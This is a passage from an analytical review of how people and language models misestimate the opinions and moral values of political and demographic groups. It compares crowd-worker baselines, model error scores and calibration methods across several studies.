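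Galesic, Olsson and Rieskamp proposed that people estimate what a population is like by recalling the people they know. Friends and relatives tend to resemble us, so this produces false consensus even in someone who gives their own opinion no special weight. In a Dutch survey they published in 2012, people described their own social circles fairly accurately, and their errors about the country were consistent with generalizing from those circles.

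If this is right, people should predict better when researchers ask about their acquaintances instead of the whole country. Galesic and other colleagues later asked people how their social contacts would vote. This improved forecasts of the 2016 US and 2017 French election results, compared with asking people only about their own intentions.

Sampling from acquaintances also explains some errors that hostility can't. Sigelman and Niemi found in 2001 that Black Americans were more likely than white Americans to overestimate the size of the Black population. Fear of a minority is unlikely to make its own members overestimate its size, but Black Americans probably know more Black people than the average American does. People can misjudge their own group for the same reason. *Thinking you're different matters more for belonging than being different* mentions research finding that first-generation,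 low-income and international students misperceived the norms at their universities.

People often have only tiny samples of out-groups, so they rely on news coverage or social media. The theory fits less well with Mastroianni and Dana's results, in which people who had lived through the period in question were no more accurate, even though they should have had a better sample of its opinions.

### Exaggerating how groups differ

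A person who knows that two groups disagree may overestimate how much they disagree. *Stereotypes* (Bordalo, Coffman, Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2016) describes one way this could happen. When people think about a group, they think of answers that are more common in it than in some comparison group, even if few of its members give those answers.

One simple version of the model multiplies each answer's true share in a group by the ratio of that share to the answer's share in the other group, then rescales the results to sum to 100%. Suppose 30% of one party and 10% of the other want to ban a certain kind of speaker from campuses. In the first party, support for the ban gets a weight of $30\times 30/10=90$, and opposition gets $70\times 70/90\approx 54$. The guess for support in the first party is then $90/(90+54)$, or about 62%. The model predicts that people will mistake this minority view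 for the majority view because it is three times as common in the first party as in the other.

The model predicts large errors where groups really differ and small ones where they don't. It also predicts that people will describe the same group differently depending on the group they compare it with. Bursztyn and Yang note that the lopsided errors in their data fit stereotyping as well as several other theories.

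People also seem to assume that someone who is different in one way will be different in others. In *Theory of mind on demand* (2026), participants who explained their guesses about others made this assumption. It has some basis, since political opinions are correlated. But in the follow-up by Payne and colleagues, the average correlation between paired statements was only 0.34, so knowing one of a person's answers left a lot of uncertainty about the other.

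### Pulling percentages toward the middle

Landy, Guay and Marghetis (2017), in *Bias and ignorance in demographic perception*, proposed an explanation that applies to any group. People overestimate small shares and underestimate large ones in many unrelated tasks, such as judging what proportion of dots on a screen are black. A person who is unsure of a share may sensibly move their estimate toward a typical value. Landy and colleagues call this rescaling, and they assume that people do it in terms of odds, the share who belong to the group divided by the share who don't:

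$$\log\frac{\hat p}{1-\hat p}=\gamma\log\frac{p}{1-p}+(1-\gamma)\log\delta.$$

Here $p$ is the share the person has in mind, $\hat p$ is the answer they give, and $\delta$ is the odds of a typical share. The weight $\gamma$ is 1 for someone who trusts their impression completely and falls toward 0 as they become less sure.

Suppose immigrants make up 10% of a country, and a respondent has an accurate impression of that share. Let the typical share be 50%, so that $\delta=1$, and let $\gamma=1/2$. The odds of the answer are then the square root of the true odds. A share of 10% has odds of 1 to 9, and the square root is 1 to 3, so the respondent answers 25%, two and a half times the true figure. This overestimate need not reflect fear of immigrants, because the same respondent would also say that 25% of people are left-handed, when the true figure is about 10%.

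The error can even be correlated with hostility. A second respondent who dislikes immigrants, has met few of them and is therefore less sure might have $\gamma=1/4$. With the same 10% in mind, this person would answer 37%. People who feel threatened by minorities have been found to give higher estimates of their size. They might believe the minorities are larger, but Landy and colleagues raise the possibility that they are just less certain.

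The calculation can also be used to work back from an answer to the impression behind it. If $\gamma$ is 1/2, someone who answers 20% has a share of about 6% in mind. If the true share is between those two figures, their answer is too high even though their impression is too low. Landy and colleagues found this pattern in a 2014 Ipsos survey of 11,527 people in 14 countries. Respondents in every country overestimated its immigrant population, in some cases eightfold, but most of the estimates were lower than the model predicts for groups of that size. Across all the questions, the typical error fell from 17 percentage points to 6 once Landy and colleagues allowed for rescaling.

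That improvement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the curve was fitted to the same guesses and would fit well whatever had produced its shape. Marghetis, Guay and colleagues ran a better test in *The psychophysics of society* (2018). They asked 400 online workers about 24 groups, including some that nobody has reason to fear, such as Americans who live east of the Mississippi. On average, participants overestimated the size of all 14 groups that make up less than half the population and underestimated the size of all 10 larger ones. People who knew less about politics or were worse with numbers pulled their estimates further toward the middle, as the theory predicts. YouGov found a similar pattern in 2025 when it asked 3,906 Americans about groups that included pet owners and car owners.

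With two options, the uniform baseline is also 50%, so a rescaled estimate mixes the person's knowledge with that baseline. The respondent who knew the true share of immigrants would still get a total variation distance of 0.15. Some of the error in a human baseline may therefore come from the difficulty of turning an impression into a percentage, rather than from ignorance.

### Telling the explanations apart

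*Quirks of cognition explain why we dramatically overestimate the size of minority groups* (Guay, Marghetis and colleagues, 2025) applies rescaling to Americans' estimates of the size of their Black, Latino, Muslim, Asian and Jewish populations, among others. Rescaling explains estimates of a group's size well, but estimates of its opinions less well. On a two-option question, pulling a correct impression toward 50% can't turn a majority into a minority or produce a worse estimate than the uniform baseline, yet partisans' estimates in *The Perception Gap* did both. Exaggerating the differences between groups can produce both kinds of error.

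People's guesses about how opinion has changed also test the rescaling explanation. Rescaling makes changes look smaller, unless the shares are very small or very large, and it cannot reverse their direction. But Mastroianni and Dana found that people exaggerated or reversed the change on more than three-quarters of their questions. One exception that does fit rescaling is a question about intermarriage. In 1990, between 40% and 50% of Americans said they would oppose a close relative marrying someone Black, Hispanic or Asian, and the figure has since fallen to single digits. People underestimated the drop, as they would if they pulled the small recent figure toward the middle.

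Rescaling should make people more accurate when the truth is near the middle of the scale. Bursztyn and Yang looked for this pattern across all the studies they collected and found no sign of it. But the studies were very different from one another, which could easily have hidden a moderate effect.

Projection and rescaling can both make the average guess too high for small shares and too low for large ones, so this pattern isn't proof of rescaling. For example, if 10% of people hold a view and everyone follows Dawes's rule, the holders guess 67% and the rest guess 33%, for an average of 37%. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to compare holders' guesses with non-holders' guesses. The difference should be large under projection, but there should be none under rescaling if both groups are equally certain. Mastroianni and Dana's data showed a small difference, which is one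 reason to look for a stereotype that everyone shares.

In *The cognitive underpinnings of minority overestimation*, Kardosh and Sklar (2026) argue that some of the error arises earlier, in what people notice and remember. In their experiments with colleagues, participants saw sets of Black and White faces and judged the proportions. When 45% of the faces were Black, the average estimate was above 50%, which can't happen if people are pulling their answers toward a typical minority share below half. Participants also overestimated a 25% share of Black faces by more than a 25% share of White faces.

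Gayet, Sahakian and colleagues (2022) objected in *No evidence for social factors in the overestimation of individuals from minority groups* that the conclusion about social groups relied on one experiment, and that people also overestimate a minority of blue marbles among red ones. In reply, Kardosh and Sklar cite a preregistered replication that found the same difference between Black and White faces, but they accept that rescaling also contributes to overestimates of minorities.

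Hostility toward a group may still distort estimates of its size, separately from uncertainty. The Association for Psychological Science's *Outnumbered* describes a study in which participants estimated how many of a company's 500 employees were Black or gay, using survey data that pointed to 25%. Participants from outside the group who saw such coworkers as a threat to their values were more likely to overestimate the percentage. Uncertainty is a less plausible explanation here than in a national survey, because participants were given the relevant figures.

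## Crowd workers against language models on survey and book questions

People's errors about other groups are a useful baseline for language models only if both do the same task. In 2024, Meister and colleagues, who took the idea from *The Perception Gap*, asked crowd workers and five language models how the same groups had answered the same questions. They scored the estimated percentages by total variation distance, where lower is better. The workers got 0.250 and the best model, GPT-4, got 0.204. The workers' score has become the best-known human baseline for this task, but it probably isn't the score of a typical worker.

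### What the workers did

The opinion questions were the 100 contentious ones from OpinionQA, on subjects such as science, politics and personal relationships. The groups were Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black Americans and white Americans.

Meister and colleagues wrote new questions about 235 books that the New York Times had picked as the best of the past two decades. They showed 346 people short summaries of 26 books each and asked how likely they were to read each book, on a four-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely". These ratings became the reference distributions for Democrats, Republicans, men and women, with only about 18 raters per group for each book. The questions were meant to test predictions about tastes that are less directly political, though some books did divide the parties. Republicans were more interested in *Redeployment*, a former Marine's stories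 about Iraq, and Democrats in Barack Obama's *A Promised Land*.

Meister and colleagues got the human estimates from workers hired through Prolific, a website where researchers recruit people for short studies. They hired 246 workers for the opinion questions and 374 for the books. All had to be fluent in English, and they scored 93% on an attention check. Meister and colleagues paid them $12 an hour and mention no bonus for accurate estimates.

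The workers were far from representative of the country. Of those who answered the opinion questions, 73% were Democrats, 67% were women and 84% were white. The rest were Republicans, men and Black Americans, respectively, because Meister and colleagues recruited only from the groups in the study. Of those who answered the book questions, 69% were Democrats and 63% were women.

Workers first answered each question themselves, then estimated a group's answers by typing a percentage beside each option. The task had three versions, matching three prompts for the models. In one, workers estimated the answers of Americans as a whole. In another, they were told only which group to estimate, as in a persona prompt. In the third, which matched a few-shot prompt, they also saw how the group had answered five related questions. The example in the instructions asked for Gen Z's answers on whether driverless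 vehicles would change the number of traffic accident victims, and showed that 65% of Gen Z expected much less traffic in cities and 78% expected many professional drivers to lose their jobs.

OpinionQA contains near-duplicate questions whose percentages a model could copy. To avoid this, Meister and colleagues chose the five examples by finding the ten questions with the most similar wording and keeping the five with the most distinct answers.

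The workers gave their own answers just before making their estimates, while the models only made estimates. This difference may have mattered because people tend to think their own answer is common.

The benchmark also has 100 questions from international surveys, with groups from 19 countries, but Meister and colleagues collected no human estimates for them. They argued that estimating another country's opinions requires deep knowledge of that country, and that people from Western populations would give misleading results. American workers would probably have made large errors, but measuring those errors would still have allowed a comparison between models and ordinary Americans. Given only a country's name, Claude Opus had an average error of 0.275 on these questions, compared with 0.486 for the uniform guess. The models' lead over people may well be largest on these questions, but it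 can't be measured without human estimates.

### The scores

The table gives the average errors for written percentages. It lists workers' scores separately for estimates of a group they belong to and a group they don't.

| | Opinions, group named | Opinions, with examples | Books, group named | Books, with examples | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.181 | 0.179 | 0.248 | 0.208 | 0.204 |
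| Claude Opus | 0.238 | 0.146 | 0.285 | 0.207 | 0.219 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.226 | 0.211 | 0.257 | 0.208 | 0.225 |
| Claude Haiku | 0.222 | 0.200 | 0.297 | 0.221 | 0.235 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.292 | 0.280 | 0.239 | 0.226 | 0.259 |
| Workers, own group | 0.297 | 0.283 | 0.281 | 0.236 | 0.274 |
| Workers, other group | 0.322 | 0.278 | 0.273 | 0.237 | 0.278 |
| Uniform guess | 0.381 | 0.381 | 0.223 | 0.223 | 0.302 |

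GPT-4 was much more accurate than the workers on the opinion questions, with an average error of 0.180 compared with about 0.295. Its lead was much smaller on the book questions (0.228 compared with 0.257). The overall averages combine the two sets, so they make the gap in accuracy between the models and people look smaller than it was on political and social opinions.

The five examples helped Claude Opus much more than they helped people. On the opinion questions, they cut its error by 39% and the workers' by 9%. GPT-4 gained almost nothing from the examples on these questions, perhaps because it already did well with just the group's name.

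### One guess or several

Each model's published average is the mean of the four scores in its row. The workers' four scores have a mean of 0.276, but Meister and colleagues report 0.250. The mix of own-group and other-group estimates can't explain the difference, because using only the better-scoring kind in each column would still give an average of 0.271.

A likely explanation is that Meister and colleagues averaged several workers' guesses and then scored the result. Write $p$ for the true distribution and $q_1,\dots,q_n$ for the guesses of $n$ workers. Total variation distance is convex, which means that

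$$\mathrm{TV}\!\left(p,\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i\right)\ \le\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathrm{TV}(p,q_i).$$

The left side is the error of the pooled guess, and the right side is the average error of the individual guesses. Suppose 60% of a group says yes and 40% says no. One worker guesses 40/60 and another guesses 80/20, so each has an error of 0.20. Their average is 60/40, which has no error.

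Pooling doesn't help when both guesses are off in the same direction. If the true split is 60/40 and the two workers guess 70/30 and 80/20, their errors are 0.10 and 0.20. The pooled guess of 75/25 has an error of 0.15, which is the average of the two errors.

The published description is unclear about whether this happened. Meister and colleagues write that for humans they "compute the average over annotators per question", which could refer to the guesses or to their scores. Averaging the scores should have produced about 0.276, so pooling the guesses fits better. But the two tables might cover slightly different sets of workers, so recomputing from the individual estimates would be the safer way to get an exact human baseline.

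The number of estimates in each pool is also uncertain. Meister and colleagues say that each question received four estimates. If that means four for each group and each version of the task, the opinion questions needed 4,800 estimates with a named group, or about 20 from each of the 246 workers. But according to the sample instructions, each worker should have expected four questions, which would give only 984 estimates, fewer than one for each combination of question, group and version.

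Pooling the workers' guesses reduced the error by only 9%, from 0.276 to 0.250. Averaging four guesses with independent errors would cut it roughly in half, so the small drop suggests either that the workers mostly made the same mistakes or that few guesses went into each pool.

Whether GPT-3.5 ranks above or below people depends on which human score is used. Its score of 0.259 is worse than the 0.250 for people in the published comparison, but better than the 0.276 for the average individual worker. If the 0.250 is a pooled score, the published comparison is also uneven, because it sets several people's combined guess against one answer from a model.

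### Books and the simple baselines

On the book questions, a uniform guess of 25% for every option has an error of 0.223. The workers did worse, with average errors from 0.236 to 0.281. Pooling their estimates might have brought the error below 0.223, but the individual scores show no sign that workers had useful knowledge about which groups want to read which books.

The models also had trouble beating the uniform guess. When the prompt named only the group, every model's written percentages were worse than that guess. When the prompt included five examples, four of the five models beat it, by at most 0.016.

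Naming the group often made the predictions worse. Claude Opus's error on the book questions rose from 0.210 to 0.285 when the prompt named the group. Stereotyping is probably part of the reason. Across the five models, simulated Democrats had a 13% chance of being "very unlikely" to read a book and a 25% chance of being "very likely" to read it, while the real figures were 33% and 12%. The workers also overestimated how keen Democrats were, though by less. Examples of the group's actual ratings greatly reduced this error.

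Naming the group had the opposite effect on the opinion questions, where GPT-4's error fell from 0.400 to 0.181. The 0.400 is strangely high. It is worse than the uniform guess, even though a decent estimate for the whole country should be fairly close to the answers of men, women and white Americans. The models may have given something other than a national estimate when no group was named.

Meister and colleagues also report a majority baseline, which assigns the whole group to its most common answer. They put its error at about 0.7, which is impossible under that definition. The error of such a guess is one minus the share of the most common answer, so an error of 0.700 on the books means that this share averaged only 30%. With four options and a top share of 30%, a uniform guess of 25% for each answer is off by at most 0.15, which happens when three answers have 30% each and one has 10%.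 This limit also holds for averages over many books, yet the reported uniform error is 0.223.

One possible cause is that the calculation used the same answer for every question. About a third of Democrats' book ratings were "very unlikely", so always predicting that answer for Democrats would score about 0.67. Whatever the cause, the majority figures are unreliable, including the average of 0.712 across all three datasets. That average therefore can't support the claim that picking the right majority does twice as badly as the uniform guess.

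### Own group and other groups

When workers knew only which group to estimate, their average error on the opinion questions was 0.297 for their own group and 0.322 for another group. In the other three settings, the two errors differed by at most 0.008, and in two of those settings workers were slightly more accurate about the other group.

Meister and colleagues say that none of these differences is statistically significant, though this is debatable for the largest, 0.025. The two scores have margins of 0.013 and 0.014. If those are 95% confidence intervals, as in the paper's other tables, they overlap slightly, but the margin on the difference is only about 0.019, so its interval excludes zero. Still, one such result in four comparisons is weak evidence, and the true margin is wider if each worker's errors tend to be alike.

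Because 73% of the workers were Democrats, most estimates of the worker's own party were about Democrats, and most estimates of the other party were about Republicans. A difference between the two scores could therefore arise because one party's answers are harder to predict. The averages also combine results for party, sex and race. Men and women often answer survey questions alike, so a large partisan effect like the one in *The Perception Gap* could mostly disappear in the average.

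Workers who saw five of the group's answers did about equally well on their own group and on others, so the examples seem to have removed any disadvantage in judging other groups. This suggests that the disadvantage came from a lack of information rather than an unwillingness to describe other groups fairly.

### How high a standard people set

The scores support the claim that language models in 2024 could estimate American groups' opinions at least as well as ordinary people. Four of the five models beat the published human score, and all five beat the average individual worker. This matters when the alternative is a guess, such as when a researcher tries to predict which questions will divide the parties before writing a survey.

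Meister and colleagues found the result unpromising. They point out that people are known to be poor at predicting the other party's opinions, and that nobody would base social science on participants' guesses about what others think. A model that only slightly improves on such guesses is a poor replacement for a survey.

On the opinion questions, GPT-4 and Claude Opus were only about as accurate as random samples that pollsters would consider far too small. By the benchmark's figures, a random sample of 30 group members would be off by 0.136 on average. Random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a sample of about 17 people would match GPT-4's average error of 0.180, and six or seven would match the typical crowd worker. Claude Opus with five examples did about as well as a sample of 26.

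A survey of 17 people still takes time and money, though, while a model can estimate thousands of distributions in an afternoon. An error of 0.18 may be acceptable for discarding questions on which everyone agrees, but it means an average miss of 18 points on a yes-or-no question, which is too large for predicting a close vote.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* uses simple statistical predictors, rather than people, as its baseline. The main one is a lookup table that predicts a person's answer from the answers of people with the same demographic details. If too few people match, it uses a broader category, and finally everyone who answered the question. The researchers build the table from half of the respondents and test it on the other half. This baseline is more demanding than a crowd worker's guess, but it requires real answers to the same question, so it can't be used for new questions.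 A few-shot prompt suits new questions better because it needs only answers to related ones.

### Describing a distribution and producing one

Meister and colleagues also measured how much accuracy a model loses when it has to act out a distribution instead of writing down percentages. They compared its written percentages with its 30-letter strings of simulated answers, and defined the loss as

$$\frac{\text{error of the 30-letter string}}{\text{error of the written percentages}}-1.$$

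Over all three datasets, the loss was 9% for GPT-3.5, 21% for both GPT-4 and Claude Haiku, 35% for Llama 3 70B and 44% for Claude Opus. Claude Opus wrote the most accurate percentages of the five models, but its strings were worse than GPT-3.5's.

Some loss is unavoidable, because even 30 perfect draws have an error of 0.115. If this sampling error is independent of the model's own error, so that their squares add, it would raise GPT-3.5's error by about 8% and Claude Opus's by about 12%. GPT-3.5's loss may therefore be little more than sampling noise, but Claude Opus's is much too large for that.

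Meister and colleagues also tried to correct the models' overly concentrated token probabilities with temperature scaling, which flattens a distribution without changing how the options rank by probability. This reduced GPT-4's error from 0.550 to 0.273, but Llama 3 70B's only from 0.495 to 0.469. They used the true answers to choose how much to flatten, so these errors are lower than a user could expect on a new survey.

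Researchers have since found the same gap in other models and surveys. Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, used 84 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study, a survey of about 60,000 American adults. They divided respondents into 20 groups by ideology, race and gender, such as very conservative white women. For each question and group, they asked GPT-4o-mini 20 times to answer as one member of the group, and also asked it directly for the group's percentages.

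The direct percentages were closer to the real answers in 77% of the 1,680 cases. The simulated individuals agreed with one another far too much, and in many cases all 20 gave the same answer. This helped only when the real group was nearly unanimous. The direct percentages spread the answers slightly too widely, which was a much smaller error.

Liu and colleagues found both errors in six models. They measured spread by entropy, scaled so that 0 means everyone gives the same answer and 1 means a uniform distribution. Real groups averaged 0.75, written percentages 0.85 and token probabilities 0.32. Mixing the written percentages with the token probabilities gave a spread of 0.73, close to that of real groups. The mixture's top answer also matched the model's own top answer 96% of the time, compared with 72% for the written percentages alone. But the mixture's average error was 0.338, higher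 than the 0.288 for the written percentages, so matching the real spread does not necessarily make a prediction more accurate.

Training can narrow the gap, as *Sample What You Say* shows with a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. When the prompt described a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, the untrained model gave heads a probability of 68%. Larger untrained models did no better overall, and the best change to prompts or sampling removed only 19% of the error. The researchers had the model answer the same prompt many times, rewarding answers that were too rare among the other attempts and penalizing those that were too common. After training, the model gave heads a probability of 4%, still eight times too high. On kinds of distribution it hadn't seen in training, the median error was 0.38 above that of a perfect sampler.

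### Newer models on similar questions

The five models in the 2024 comparison are now several generations old. Liu and colleagues come closest to repeating it, using the same three datasets and similar prompts. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama-3.1-70B and OLMo-3.1-32B. When the prompt named only the group, the percentages the models wrote had an average error of 0.288.

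That figure includes the international questions, so it can't be compared with the workers' 0.250, but it can be compared with the older models' results. The five models from 2024 average 0.276 on the three datasets with the same type of prompt, so the newer ones did no better. This comparison is rough because Liu and colleagues included 26 countries instead of 19, and several of their models are small or were already old in 2026. Still, it provides no evidence that newer models automatically predict opinions better.

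The stronger models may have improved more. Claude Opus 4.6's error of 0.142 on the economic questions in *Emulate or Estimate?* is 48% below that of the uniform guess, while GPT-4's error on the contentious OpinionQA questions was 53% below. The questions are different, so this doesn't mean that GPT-4 was better, but it shows why a lower error on easier questions isn't evidence of progress.

Gong and colleagues measured error by the Wasserstein distance, divided by its largest possible value. When GPT-4o-mini wrote out percentages, its error averaged 0.090. This can't be compared with GPT-4's total variation distance of 0.204, because the Wasserstein measure is usually lower on questions with more than two ordered options. GPT-4o-mini predicted racial and gender groups about equally well, but was less accurate for conservatives. The survey results were published before the end of the period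 covered by the model's training data, which may therefore have included summaries of them.

Gong and colleagues could partly predict the size of the language model's error before asking it a question. A statistical model that used only the question's wording, the group and the type of prompt explained about half of the variation in error on new questions. A pollster could use such forecasts to decide which questions still need human respondents. The same approach failed for the simulated individuals, whose errors followed no pattern that the researchers could find.

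Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) tried to correct models' predictions afterward. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, they tested 15 models on 92 questions, 38 of them from OpinionQA. Their method learns a rule that converts a predicted share into a more realistic one. If a model predicts 60% for options that really get about 40%, the rule lowers future predictions of 60%, and a final step makes the shares add up to 100% again. Learning the rule requires some real survey answers, but one to ten distributions can be enough.

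The correction improved the match in 95% of the settings, by 16.3% on average. The measure runs from 0 to 100 (a perfect match) and accounts for the order of the options. Most of the gain came from predictions that were initially poor. On OpinionQA, pooling repeated single answers scored 73 before the correction and 89 after it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's written percentages already scored 91.9, and the correction lowered that score to 91.6.

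The rule uses only the predicted share, not the question, so it can fix overconfidence but can't supply missing knowledge about a group. The corrected scores were nearly the same whether or not the prompt named the group. Even before correction, naming the group made almost no difference to the written percentages on OpinionQA (83.5 without and 83.4 with). This is hard to reconcile with the large effect that Meister and colleagues found for GPT-4. They used questions on which groups often disagree, which may explain some of the difference.

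Another option is to train the model itself. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, on the public's answers to 70% of the OpinionQA questions. Training reduced the average Wasserstein distance on held-out questions from 0.22 to 0.13. Temperature scaling alone had reduced it to 0.17, so part of the improvement comes from a better spread of predicted answers. The near-duplicate questions in OpinionQA may also have made the test easier than a new survey would be. Jo predicted the answers of the public as a whole, not of separate groups.

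*Distributional Alignment for Large Language Models under Domain Shift* (Pham, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that predicts the distribution of a country's answers to a question. The system first looks up how the country answered related questions in the World Values Survey and estimates which values each answer option reflects. It reduced the Jensen-Shannon divergence by up to 44% on average compared with strong alternatives.

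*BehaviorBench* includes some of the strongest models of 2026, such as Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its tests of group distributions use economic games and personality questionnaires. In those tests, general-purpose models predicted averages well but underestimated how much people differ. Dias and colleagues found the same pattern when people estimated partisans' views.

Liu, Gong, Kambhatla, Jo and their colleagues all scored models against real survey answers, but none reported new estimates from people. The workers whom Meister and colleagues hired in 2024 are still the human baseline for these opinion and book questions.

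## Predicting the moral values of each political side

Total variation distance measures the size of an error but not its direction, so someone who overestimates how conservative Republicans are can get the same score as someone who underestimates it. Researchers studying what liberals and conservatives believe about each other's morals usually record the direction too, because they want to know whether people exaggerate real differences. More recently, researchers have asked language models the same kinds of questions.

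### What people expect of a typical liberal or conservative

Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012), in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*, studied 2,212 American visitors to Project Implicit, a research website. Just over half were liberals, and the rest were split about equally between moderates and conservatives. Participants filled out the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much someone cares about harm, fairness, loyalty to their group, respect for authority, and purity. In one half, people indicate which considerations matter in judging right and wrong, and in the other half, how much they agree with moral statements. Participants answered some versions of the questionnaire as themselves and other versions as "a typical liberal" or "a typical conservative" would.

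On average, participants correctly predicted that liberals care more about harm and fairness, and conservatives about loyalty, authority and purity. But they expected these differences to be about twice as large as they were. Across the ten scores (two per foundation, on six-point scales), liberals and conservatives differed by an average of 0.68 points, while participants predicted a difference of 1.34. Even the most extreme liberals and conservatives in the study differed by only 1.00. Graham and colleagues report average differences of 0.57 (actual) and 1.41 (predicted), which seem to also include a comparison with a national sample.

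Liberals exaggerated most, predicting a difference of 1.60 points, compared with 1.07 for conservatives and 0.99 for moderates. The largest errors came from liberals underestimating how much conservatives care about harm and fairness. But liberals also exaggerated their own side's concerns, and moderates held a milder version of the same stereotypes, so hostility toward opponents can't fully explain the exaggeration. The sample wasn't representative, and Graham and colleagues caution that its conservatives may have known more liberals than most conservatives do.

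People can also expect differences that don't exist. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a review of research on moral dilemmas, describes studies in which liberals and conservatives each expected their own side to be more sensitive to moral norms, but their answers showed no reliable difference. Liberals gave more weight to consequences, which neither side expected.

### Placing the parties on political issues

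The American National Election Study has collected similar predictions about policy since 1970. Respondents place themselves on a seven-point scale, such as one from a government health insurance plan (1) to private insurance (7), and then place the Democratic and Republican parties on it. *Perceiving Political Polarization in the United States* (Westfall, Van Boven and colleagues, 2015) analyzed ten such issues and found that the perceived difference between the parties was often twice the real one.

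That factor of two applies to differences measured in standard deviations. The exaggeration is smaller in scale points, because respondents' placements of a party vary less than its supporters' own views. Respondents placing "the party" may also have had its politicians in mind, whereas the real answers come from ordinary supporters.

### Asking models the same question

In *Examining the Alignment of Large Language Models Through Representative Heuristics*, Jeoung, Ge and colleagues (2025) gave the election study's questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini Pro, Llama 2 70B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-72B. Each prompt described the issue and asked, "Where would you place the Republicans on a scale of 1 to 7?" or the same question about Democrats. They ran each question 20 times and averaged the answers.

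They measured exaggeration with a formula from the theory that people overweight the answers that are more typical of one group than of another. Write $\mu_R$ and $\mu_D$ for the real average answers of Republicans and Democrats, and $\hat\mu_R$ for the predicted Republican average. Then

$$\hat\mu_R=\mu_R+\gamma(\mu_R-\mu_D).$$

The number $\gamma$ is the overshoot as a fraction of the real difference between the parties. It is 0 if the prediction is exact, 1 if it overshoots by that whole difference, and negative if it puts Republicans too close to Democrats.

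On health insurance, Republicans averaged 4.90 and Democrats 3.10, a difference of 1.80. Survey respondents placed the Republican Party at 5.13, 0.23 too high, so $\gamma=0.23/1.80\approx 0.13$. GPT-3.5 placed Republicans at 6.9, 2.0 too high, so $\gamma\approx 1.11$.

Across the ten issues, all six models had a higher average $\gamma$ than people. People averaged 0.44, Llama 3 0.59, Qwen 0.76, Llama 2 0.86, GPT-4 0.89, and both GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.66. One question, on women's rights, inflated people's average because the parties were only 0.27 points apart, so a modest error produced a $\gamma$ of 3.26. People's median was 0.12, while the medians for GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 2 ranged from 0.56 to 1.48.

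The estimated distances between the parties give the same ranking. On the nine questions with seven-point scales, Democrats and Republicans were actually 1.13 points apart on average. People estimated a gap of 1.52 points, Llama 2 estimated 2.15, and GPT-3.5 estimated 3.70.

However, the comparison is less fair to the models than to people. The survey answers span decades, and Westfall and colleagues found that the actual distance between the parties nearly doubled between 1968 and 2008. Respondents were describing the parties of their own day, but the prompts gave no year, so the models may have described recent parties. Even an accurate description of recent parties would look exaggerated against the pooled answers. For the question on the rights of accused criminals, the survey data end in 1978. If the parties are now about 2.3 points apart, twice the pooled average, Llama 2 didn't exaggerate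 the distance, but GPT-3.5 still did.

### What the direction of an error adds

On the question about accused criminals, an unsigned score would miss the direction of the errors. Republicans averaged 4.56 on a scale where 7 means stopping crime regardless of the rights of the accused. People placed them at 4.09 and GPT-4 at 5.0. The two errors are nearly the same size, 0.47 and 0.44, but people's estimate was too moderate and GPT-4's was too tough. The errors nearly cancel when the two predictions are averaged, giving 4.55.

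Jeoung and colleagues calculated the signed measure, $\gamma$, only from the predictions about Republicans. On average, GPT-4 placed Republicans 0.46 points too far to the right and Democrats 1.46 points too far to the left, so $\gamma$ leaves out most of GPT-4's exaggeration.

### Moral foundations

Jeoung and colleagues also asked the models to fill out the Moral Foundations Questionnaire as Republicans or Democrats would, and compared the results with the answers of 266 Republicans and 450 Democrats. They had no human predictions for these questions. The averages published by Graham and colleagues are a rough substitute, although they come from a different sample and describe conservatives rather than Republicans. The table gives $\gamma$ for each foundation.

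| | Harm | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.10 | 0.96 | 1.76 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4 | −0.44 | −0.49 | 2.14 | 1.25 | 0.48 |
| Gemini Pro | −0.04 | 1.13 | 1.05 | 0.49 | −0.40 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.06 | 1.13 | 0.22 | 0.09 | −0.16 |
| Llama 2 70B | −0.55 | 0.18 | 0.86 | −0.13 | −0.27 |

People exaggerated the differences between the two sides on every moral foundation. The models were much less consistent. GPT-4 exaggerated Republicans' loyalty and respect for authority more than people did. It also overestimated their concern about harm and fairness, whereas people underestimated conservatives' concern about both.

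Averaged over the foundations, people's $\gamma$ is 0.99, higher than that of any of the six models. Qwen comes closest at 0.90, and Llama 3 is at −0.33. Llama 2's average of 0.02 is close to the ideal of zero, but again only because $\gamma$ leaves out Democrats. The published figures imply that the parties actually differed by about 0.6 points on average. Llama 2 predicted a difference of 1.04, about 1.8 times the real one, and Gemini predicted 1.55, about 2.6 times. In their own study, people predicted about twice the real difference. So the models' greater exaggeration on policy questions doesn't clearly extend to moral values.

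### Prompts meant to reduce exaggeration

Jeoung and colleagues tried three changes to the prompt. One warned the model against overestimating whatever is typical of a group, another asked the model for reasons, and the third showed the model its first answer with the warning and asked for a revision. They report that asking for reasons worked best on the political questions and that revision worked best on the moral ones.

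They measured success with a different number, $\kappa$. To calculate it, they took the answer that best separates a model's Republicans from its Democrats, divided the share of the model's Republican answers that fall on that option by the share of its Democratic answers that do, and then divided the result by the share of real Republicans who chose it. On the political questions, GPT-4's average $\kappa$ fell from 115 to 33 when the prompt asked for reasons, to 27 with the warning and to 25 with revision. Qwen's average barely changed, and the warning raised Llama 3's from 11 to 17.

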